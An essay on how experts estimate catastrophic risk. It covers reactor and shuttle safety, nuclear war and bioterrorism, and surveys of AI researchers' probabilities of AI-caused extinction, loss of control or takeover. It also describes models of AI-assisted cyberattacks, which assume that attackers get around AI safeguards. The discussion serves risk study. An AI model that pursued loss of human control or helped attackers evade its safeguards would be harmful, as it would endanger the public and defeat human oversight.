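A technical discovery soon made probabilities harder to avoid. Until 1966, regulators assumed that the containment building would hold the radioactivity from even the worst accident, so they did not need to know how often one would happen. That year, experts reviewing two large new reactors realized that a molten core might break through containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that from then on the industry had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable.

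Reactor makers were willing to supply the probabilities. General Electric told regulators that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed was less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a senior AEC adviser, complained of "fake probabilities". Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Epler, a consultant to the regulators' advisory committee, had estimated about one failure per 1,000 attempts by including common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several components. This had already happened at a West German reactor, where a shared manufacturing defect disabled shutdown relays.

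The staff then set an informal target of one in a million per year for a major accident, and a tenth of that for any single scenario. They had no way to check whether a plant met it.

The political pressure came from several sources. In 1970 Mike Gravel, a junior senator from Alaska who had opposed nuclear tests in his state, asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised a new study. It first planned to use about $200,000 and a few staff members, who were overworked and made no progress. In 1971 a federal court ordered the commission to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reviews. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to justify leaving out the worst accidents, which it had done because it judged their probability to be 10⁻⁸. The Joint Committee, afraid of losing control over nuclear policy, also pressed for the study.

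Hanauer met Rasmussen in March 1972 to plan the study. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered. James Ramey, the most influential of the commissioners, did not want Rasmussen to estimate deaths until he had convincing probabilities. Ramey also added the comparison with everyday risks that later became the notorious executive summary. Meanwhile, a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue to obtain the old update, and the commission decided it would have to release it.

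In May 1973, before doing much work on the fault trees, Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects. Ramey dropped his opposition, so the commissioners approved the study expecting it to confirm the familiar figure. The detailed trees showed that meltdowns were much more probable than the commissioners had supposed, and the AEC published the result anyway. This is better evidence of the method's value than a reassuring answer would have been, because the analysts reached a conclusion their sponsor didn't want.

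### NASA and the shuttle

NASA began using fault trees in the 1960s and ran into similar problems. Bartel notes that the results were highly uncertain, and that the agency began to move away from the method around the time the nuclear industry adopted it. Opponents of nuclear power used this coincidence in their arguments.

Trudy Bell and Karl Esch reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 1989 that General Electric had calculated for NASA that the chance of landing people on the Moon and bringing them back was below 5%. NASA's administrator feared that the number would do irreparable harm if it became public, and ended the work. Astronauts went on to land on six of seven attempts, and every crew came home. If the chance had really been 5% per attempt, the odds against so many successes would have been about ten million to one. NASA had good reason to distrust the number, but it would have needed a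 better analysis to find out what was wrong with it.

For the space shuttle, NASA relied instead on lists of critical parts. Engineers recorded how each part might fail and what would follow, but not how likely the failure was. In 1982 they reclassified a joint in the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters as having no dependable backup. Hundreds of other items had the same classification, so it did little to help managers decide which one to fix first. On January 28, 1986, seals in that joint failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart with seven people on board.

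The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100, among working engineers, to one in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

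Feynman compared these figures with the record of earlier rockets. A safety officer at the launch range had counted 121 failures in about 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or one in 24. Feynman accepted that a mature design might fail only once in 50 flights, or with special care less than once in 100, but he doubted that one in 1,000 could be achieved. NASA officials had told the safety officer that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was necessarily close to 100%. Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 100% or that it should be.

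In a later memoir, Feynman described asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that a main engine failure would end a flight. The engineers gave figures of around one in 200 or 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, but when Feynman pressed him, he said one in 100,000. His first answer had looked more cautious than the engineers' estimates, but it hid his belief that failure was far less likely than they thought.

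NASA began commissioning PRAs after the accident. In one of the first, Élisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck studied the shuttle's heat-protection tiles and found that about 15% of them accounted for 85% of the risk from tile failure. They named insulation falling from the fuel tank as one possible cause of damage. In 2003 a piece of that insulation hit the shuttle Columbia and broke a wing panel made of a different material from the tiles, and the shuttle broke up on its return. The analysts had identified the danger but had not predicted the exact accident. A wider study in 1995 had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 130 per flight.

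By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68. The chance of losing at least two was 39% under the engineers' estimate of one loss in 100 flights, and about one in a million under the managers' estimate of one in 100,000.

NASA's analysts also used what they had learned to recalculate the risk of past flights. They put it at roughly one in ten for the early flights and one in 90 for the last ones. They found that the risk had hardly changed over the first 25 flights and had fallen mainly after the two accidents, when engineers redesigned the parts responsible. These figures are not a fair test of the method, because an analyst who knows which parts failed can easily make an old risk look obvious. They are at least compatible with the record. NASA lost only Challenger in the first 25 flights, and at a risk of one in ten per flight, the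 chance of losing no more than one shuttle was 27%.

### Whether distrust produces numbers

The historian Theodore Porter explains such histories in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) by arguing that experts prefer to rely on judgement when their authority is secure, and turn to strict calculation when powerful outsiders distrust them. "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide," he writes. In 1853 a committee of the British parliament asked leading actuaries for a rule to tell sound insurance companies from unsound ones. The actuaries replied that no formula could replace an experienced actuary. Engineers in the US Army developed uniform rules for comparing the costs and benefits of dams because railways, power companies and rival agencies kept challenging their projects.

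The 1972 reactor study fits this well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian writes that AEC officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very improbable. They acted when a senator, a court and a rival agency would no longer accept their word. NASA fits too, because during Apollo it had enough public confidence to do without a number that embarrassed it, and it no longer had that confidence after Challenger.

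Outside pressure made the AEC try again in 1972, but distrust does not explain why this attempt succeeded when those of 1953 and 1965 had failed. General Electric's first attempt was also a response to doubters, though these were a few physicists on a committee, and Hanford's secrecy kept the public out of it. By 1972, analysts had fault trees, better computers and more records of component failures, which let Rasmussen produce an estimate.

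Pressure to give a number can also produce a bad one. NASA's estimate of a one in 100,000 chance of an accident appeared in a 1985 safety analysis for missions that would carry plutonium. The analysis required a figure, and managers could supply one without a method for calculating it. Porter's thesis is therefore a better guide to when experts will publish numbers than to whether those numbers are reliable.

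### Nuclear war

Such an estimate seems at least as necessary for nuclear war as for reactors. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer and cryptographer, published one in 2008 in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*. He counted three events in 50 years, or 0.06 per year, that could have started a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. One of them did, so he put the probability of that step at one third. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same chance that this use would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying the four numbers gives a probability of full-scale nuclear war between 0.02% and 0.5% per year, or between 1% and 22% over 50 years.

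There has been no nuclear war in the roughly 77 years since a second country acquired nuclear weapons. By the rule of three, that rules out only rates above about 4% per year. Hellman's upper figure is eight times lower than this limit, so it depends less on his model than Rasmussen's estimate did on the fault trees. The weak part of Hellman's estimate is the two judgements about escalation. President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sat in the same meetings during the Cuban crisis, but Kennedy reportedly thought the chance of war was between one in three and even, while Bundy later put it no higher than one in 100.

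Hellman considered his own estimate preliminary and asked leading scientific bodies to produce a proper one. According to a paper from Johns Hopkins APL, a defence research laboratory, his proposal led Congress to order a study. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published it as *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), but it contains no estimate of either risk.

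Congress had asked the committee to review methods, so the lack of an estimate is not in itself a refusal to give one. But the committee also doubted, for several reasons, that an overall figure would be much use for policy. Nuclear war and nuclear terrorism have so few precedents that analysts have little direct evidence, and they can learn only a limited amount about a war with modern weapons even from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They must often depend on experts, who bring their own biases. The committee also listed seven types of path to nuclear war, including accidents, unauthorized launches and escalation from a conventional war, and warned that these overlap, since a false alarm, for instance, is more dangerous during a crisis.

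Reactor analysts faced versions of all these problems, but the committee's remaining reason is that the people whose actions an analyst must predict can learn, bluff and adapt. An enemy may attack a place because the defender thinks it is safe, while an engineer's judgment that a pump is reliable does not make the pump more likely to fail. More data helps less when the people it describes may respond to the conclusions. The IPCC does not assign probabilities to emissions scenarios for a related reason, which is that emissions depend on choices people have yet to make.

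The National Academies committee still thought analysts could usefully estimate how often a detector at a border crossing would notice radioactive material, or how much one safety measure would reduce a risk compared with another. It concluded that relative estimates may be more useful to officials than absolute ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took much the same position in 1979, when it allowed its staff to compare designs but not to rely on Rasmussen's totals.

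A government still has to decide how much to spend on preventing nuclear war, and a comparison between two detectors can't settle that. Others have estimated the total risk. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters. Spread evenly over the period, those are about 0.24% and 0.05% per year, both within Hellman's range. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three estimates draw on the same few crises.

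Estimates of nuclear terrorism differ far more. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar's office surveyed some 80 security specialists, whose average estimate was a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Matthew Bunn of Harvard reached the same figure in 2006 with a model of how terrorists might acquire nuclear material. The political scientist John Mueller listed about 20 obstacles that a terrorist group would have to overcome. A group with an even chance of overcoming each one would succeed about once in a million attempts, and a group with a one-in-three chance about once in 3.5 billion.

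Mueller's figures are for a single attempt, but even 1,000 attempts at one in a million would give only a 0.1% chance of success. The steps he multiplies are not independent, since a group with a corrupt insider at a weapons laboratory might clear several obstacles at once. Rasmussen's team had to guard against the same problem. The number of obstacles also depends on how finely the analyst divides the task, and he can make the answer as small as he likes by adding steps and giving each an even chance. No attack took place in the ten years after the Lugar survey, but that was the more probable outcome even if the chance of an attack was 29%, so it doesn't show which estimate was better.

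### Bioterrorism

The government calculated the risk of bioterrorism in detail, but the scientists who reviewed the calculation objected to it. After a 2004 presidential directive, the Department of Homeland Security built an event tree for attacks with 28 biological agents. The tree covered each step from the choice of agent and target, through production and release, to the number of deaths. Intelligence specialists supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices. The department published its first assessment in 2006 and planned to use the results to set priorities for vaccines and other defences.

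A committee of the National Research Council, the National Academies' research arm, reviewed the model in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008) and advised the government not to rely on the model in its existing form. The committee's chairman, Gregory Parnell, later joined the committee on nuclear war and is listed as a member in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024).

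The reviewers' main objection was that the model treated terrorists' decisions like random equipment failures. Suppose that an attack on either of two cities would succeed 40% of the time, and that experts consider the cities equally likely targets. The government then improves one city's defences, reducing the success rate there to 10%. In an event tree that keeps the probability of each target fixed, the average chance of success falls from 40% to 25%. But terrorists who notice the improvement will attack the other city, where their chance of success is still 40%, so the risk has not fallen. The reviewers wanted analysts to work out how an intelligent attacker would respond to each defence.

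They also criticized the department for reporting each agent's risk only as a share of the total. If a new treatment halved deaths from every agent, the shares would stay the same and wouldn't reflect the improvement. This qualifies the later committee's advice on relative estimates. A ratio between the risk with and without a certain defence can guide a decision, but a ranking of threats can't show whether any defence is worth its cost.

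Barry Ezell and colleagues, several of whom had worked with the department, replied in *Risk Analysis* in 2010. They agreed that terrorists adapt, but argued that experts can account for this when they estimate probabilities, and can update their estimates when the defences change. A model of an intelligent attacker also needs assumptions about what the attacker wants and knows, which the defender may get wrong. In the example, the terrorists might not know that one city had improved its defences, and the true reduction would then be between zero and 15 percentage points. Calculating both extremes would show an official how much the reduction depends on what the terrorists know, even if nobody can estimate the probability of an attack.

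## Do machine learning researchers refuse to give numbers?

Machine learning researchers have a reputation for being as reluctant to give numbers as the experts who refused to answer the Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 poll. Whether they deserve that reputation depends on where the number would appear. An anonymous survey answer commits a researcher to much less than a public estimate does. Neither requires the method and evidence that readers would expect to support a number in a technical paper or a company's risk report.

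### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading machine learning conferences since 2016. According to Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they’ve created*, about a fifth of the researchers invited to the first survey answered. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that the results of human-level AI would be "extremely bad, e.g. human extinction". The median was 5% again in 2022, although AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions a similar survey that found 2%.

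The next round covered authors from five conferences and a journal. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) went to 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The most general question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this, with no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to that question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very large probabilities, which raised the mean well above the median.

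AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 replies remained. On the general question, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents to the same survey gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these conferences.

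Of the 1,580 respondents, 1,489 (94%) gave a probability for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 95% in 2023. This figure is quoted less often but is better evidence about reluctance. In 2023, people most often skipped the question about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, but 90% of those who saw it still answered. The researchers who ignored the invitation can't be counted as refusing to give numbers, because AI Impacts had told them only that the survey was about the future of AI progress.

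### Who answers, and what the wording does

After Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that researchers who are unworried about AI might not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. AI Impacts replies in its methods *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. It adds that only about 10% said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and that the median among people who had thought about the subject a little or hardly at all was also 5%.

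These replies make it unlikely that committed worriers produced the median, but we can't tell from them what the people who didn't answer think. In the December 2024 round, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the risk at 10% or more. That is about 760 researchers, which is enough to disprove the claim that nobody in the field is worried, but fewer than 4% of those invited. A claim about half of all AI researchers therefore depends on the more than 90% who didn't answer holding similar views.

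Self-selection can change such numbers a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject a similar question, and their average answer beforehand was 50.5%.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. One of the three questions in 2023 asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The general question included those disasters, so the narrower question should have had an equal or lower median, but its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made disaster look more probable.

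The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect in an experiment. Some participants first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than those from people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1% into a percentage box, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. This reply addresses rounding, but not the possibility that the box itself leads people to choose a number between 1 and 100. AI Impacts concedes that its respondents' predictions are often inconsistent, and that many respondents may have been thinking of outcomes short of literal extinction.

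Researchers can also state a probability without being preoccupied with the danger. Portfolio reports that in a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' general question. Their median answer was 10%, the same as the latest human median. Because language models learn from human writing, this adds little independent evidence about the risk. But it does show that a system with no method for estimating the risk can still produce a credible-looking number.

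### What counts as a catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament used a stricter definition than AI Impacts did, counting humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause this by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Participants wrote long explanations of their answers, but *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that these were not based on quantitative models, and that few people changed their minds even though the organizers paid them for persuading others.

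*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey about nearer and smaller disasters. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. In late 2025, 272 experts went through three rounds on 24 kinds of risk. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. If organizations and governments added no further precautions, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With "pragmatic mitigations", the average remained above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

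| Exercise | Outcome | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI authors, 2023 | Extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | No limit | Median 5% |
| Survey of AI authors, December 2024 | The same | No limit | Median 10% |
| Tournament, AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
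| Delphi panel, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization | By late 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The 10% in the last row describes a far milder event than the 10% in the second. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so a loss large enough to count as catastrophic by the financial test has already happened. The scale also leaves a gap between "severe" financial losses, which stop at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion, so an expert who expects a loss of $50 billion has no category to choose. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different harms in mind, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold.

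Readers also can't add the risks up. The panel gave its highest probability, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. If the 18 risks were independent, and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%. The risks do overlap, since a biological weapon designed with AI would count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon, but nobody asked the panel how much. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief, not "calibrated real-world frequencies". The forecasts run only to 2030, so people will soon be able to compare them with what happened.

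### Estimates in public

Some researchers also give numbers under their own names. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, then wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high", as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

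These numbers are hard to compare. Spread evenly over the periods they cover, Hubinger's minimum is about 1% a year and Williams's figure is about 33% a year, but only Williams's is conditional. Irving gave no period. Such details also get lost when other people repeat the numbers. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) places the danger in "this decade", while the article itself correctly gives Hubinger's period as "within the next decade", which ends about six years later.

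A few named people don't show how common this is. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of leading AI companies and had published 12 of them when the Czech site SMARTmania wrote about the series. According to its article, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are over-represented. The interviews therefore show that people inside these companies can give a number in public, but not what share of the field would be willing to.

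Other prominent researchers describe the risk in words rather than numbers. In September, Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). By November he saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and adds that such short horizons are unusual even among people who worry about AI. Christiano doesn't object to numbers in principle, since he published several in 2023, including a 22% chance of an AI takeover.

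### Reasons for holding back

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave a plain reason for withholding a number and then gave one anyway. "Nobody knows how to estimate it," he told the BBC, before adding that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* includes both remarks. They are compatible if the 10% is a degree of belief and the first remark is about the lack of a method, but a listener who hears only the 10% won't know that a method is lacking.

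Coxon says that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If Coxon is right, some of the vague language reflects concern for reputation more than doubt about the evidence. But this is one former employee's account, and Hubinger published his estimate while still working at Anthropic.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have a different reason for not offering a percentage. They mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as a prediction about any superhuman AI built with present methods.

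AI Impacts agrees with Hickman that people who withhold a number are still making a forecast. It writes that "there is not an alternative to making guesses about the future", because a government that speeds up or restricts a technology is already guessing how large the harms will be. It accepts that a trustworthy model would be better and doesn't claim that its respondents' guesses are reliable. Hickman's complaint about vague words also applies to Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, who has compared the current path to "playing Russian roulette with humanity". One bullet in six chambers gives a 17% chance of death, which is close to the average answer in the surveys, but his audience can't tell whether he meant anything that exact.

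### Grades in official documents

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that many governments support. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, described the range of expert opinion on loss of control. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood that still deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. The report did not specify whether "modest" meant 1% or 20%.

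AI companies have graded their own models in similar terms. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic judged the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be very low but not completely negligible. It did not tie those words to numerical ranges, whereas the IPCC does so for "likely" and "very unlikely". OpenAI's 2025 framework used the grades "High" and "Critical" for a model's capabilities. A model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon would rate as High, regardless of how many people were likely to try.

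A researcher can call the risk from one model low and still give a high estimate for the future. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that Hubinger's 10% was not Anthropic's official figure, and that he also called the risk from today's models low. He was worried about far more capable systems. But even if the risk per model stays constant, it can add up over many releases. Suppose, for example, that a company releases 40 models over ten years and that each has a 0.25% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 10%, though many people would call 0.25% low. If "low" means one in a million, the total is one in 25,000. A regulator can't tell from the word "low" alone which of these the company believes.

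Replacing the word with a number would not be enough if outsiders couldn't check the number. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded after 11 weeks at Anthropic that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, and Mother Jones says the company considered that evidence proprietary. METR was estimating speed, not the chance of a catastrophe, but outsiders would have the same trouble checking a probability based on the same kind of evidence.

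Machine learning researchers who take surveys do give numbers, and several well-known researchers have given their own in public. The reputation for reluctance is most plausible for formal documents, since the official reports of 2025 described the largest risks in words rather than numbers. But a few reports can't establish what a whole field does. Establishing that would require taking a random sample of machine learning papers on AI risk and counting how many give a probability of catastrophe, and how many of those explain where it came from.

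## What happens when these methods are applied to AI?

Since 2025, a few research groups have tried to estimate the risk from AI with methods borrowed from reactor safety and similar fields. AI companies mostly test whether a model can do something dangerous, and add precautions if it can. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object that a capability is a source of risk, not the risk itself. A model's score on a hacking test does not show how many criminals will use the model, whom they will attack or how much damage they will do. Estimating these requires a risk model, a causal chain from a hazard to a harm with a probability or size attached to each step.

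### Bands instead of failure rates

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reactor analysts' aim of tracing the routes from a hazard to a harm, but drops failure rates for separate parts. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network has no comparable parts. Its developers also keep retraining it, and it may fail in ways they never considered. The paper compares the task to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

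The assessor starts with an AI system's abilities, its knowledge, the tools it can use and the areas of society it could affect. The assessor traces possible chains of events from these features to harms, and also works back from harms to the features that would allow them. The assessor gives each chain a likelihood band and a severity band instead of exact numbers, and a workbook combines the results into a "risk report card". The assessor must also record the assumptions behind each judgement.

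Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote the formula that Wisakanto's team suggests for likelihood:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose an assessor puts the first probability between 0.1 and 1, the second between 0.01 and 0.1, and the third between 0.001 and 0.01. The product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 1,000, a factor of 1,000, even though each band spans only a factor of ten. If a regulator's limit were one in 100,000, the assessor could not say whether the system met it. The bands are more useful for sorting large risks from small ones and for showing critics which assumption to challenge.

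### From a test score to a damage estimate

Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI wanted more exact results. Their method has six steps. The analyst first chooses scenarios, each with a particular attacker, target and form of attack. The analyst then breaks each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Multiplying these four numbers gives the expected damage per year.

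Third, the analyst uses past attacks to estimate these quantities for a world where AI gives attackers no real help. Fourth, the analyst chooses tests of AI ability that bear on each quantity. Fifth, experts judge how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a certain score on those tests. They follow the IDEA protocol, making private estimates before and after a discussion. Finally, a computer fits probability distributions to the experts' answers and draws from them repeatedly, much as Rasmussen's team did with component failure rates.

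Murray and colleagues, like Hickman, value numbers because events can prove them wrong, for instance if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage hardly changes. But so far there is little data on harm that anyone can attribute to AI.

Even the total damage from cybercrime is uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI recorded only $16.6 billion of reported losses in 2024. A tenfold rise would probably be visible even in figures this rough. But Murray's team illustrates the kind of claim its method allows with an extra $1 billion a year, which would be 0.2% of the central estimate and too little to detect in the total.

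### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. They range from amateurs sending phishing emails, which trick people into handing over money or passwords, to a powerful state's hackers stealing secrets. The others include data theft, sabotage of infrastructure, and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

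The team described each attack with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 types of step, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. In the models, an attack succeeds only if every included step succeeds. Baseline figures came from government agencies, police, security companies and the press, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model.

The team used two sets of 40 tasks each to represent AI ability. Cybench contains hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team first considered attackers with the best AI of October 2025, which could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. It also considered attackers with a future AI that could reliably solve all the tasks. The "current" results are therefore a year out of date.

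No data link scores on either test to success in real attacks, so the team had to rely on judgement. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. The other eight scenarios would have taken far more of their time, so the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

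The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the humans. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70% too low, their product would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts did expect much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts, in places by more than a factor of ten.

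The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI, even though their instructions said it could also do everything the weaker one could. The humans made mistakes too. One gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without having looked at the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with the AI that could solve every task. AI raised the expected damage mainly by attracting more attackers in some scenarios, and by making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging in others.

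Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that an unreliable AI tool could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that expected damage also fell because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. The team's formula for the mean of a quantity adds the lowest value, the highest value and four times the most likely value, then divides by six. Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $1 million but could be anything from zero to $20 million, which gives a mean of $4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI will raise the most likely damage to $1.2 million, with a range of $0.2 million to $4 million, which gives a mean of $1.5 million.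 The estimate was meant to show that AI makes attacks worse, but the mean falls by more than 60%, only because the new range omits the rare, very expensive attacks.

The same flaw could have hidden part of the increase in the other scenarios. The largest increase from current AI was for amateur phishing, but neither set of tasks measures how well a model deceives people. The simulated experts therefore had to infer its skill at writing fraudulent emails from its skill at solving hacking puzzles. The increase may well be real, since language models write convincing emails, but the test scores are weak evidence of its size.

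Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could get around every safeguard on the AI and that defenders would not improve their defences in response, which raises their estimates. They also left out entirely new kinds of attack and may have missed the most extreme losses, which lowers them. Nobody can say which errors are larger, just as Lewis's group could not say whether Rasmussen's meltdown figure was too high or too low. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they published mainly so that other experts could say which ones they dispute.

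### How small gains multiply

A three-step attack shows why modest help from AI can matter, and why the arithmetic can mislead. Suppose a criminal must get into a company's network, reach its main servers and lock the files before anyone notices. Each step succeeds 30% of the time without AI and 39% of the time with it. If the steps are independent, AI raises the chance of completing the attack from 2.7% to 5.9%. Each step is only 1.3 times as likely to succeed, but the whole attack is 2.2 times as likely. If AI also multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and the damage per successful attack by 1.3 each, the expected damage would be 4.8 times as high.

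Now suppose that half the companies have weak security and half have strong security, and that AI helps only against the weak ones. The averages for each step are the same as before.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step, weak company | 50% | 68% | 1.4 times |
| Each step, strong company | 10% | 10% | None |
| Each step, average | 30% | 39% | 1.3 times |
| Whole attack, assuming independent steps | 2.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 times |
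| Whole attack, counting weak and strong companies separately | 6.3% | 15.8% | 2.5 times |

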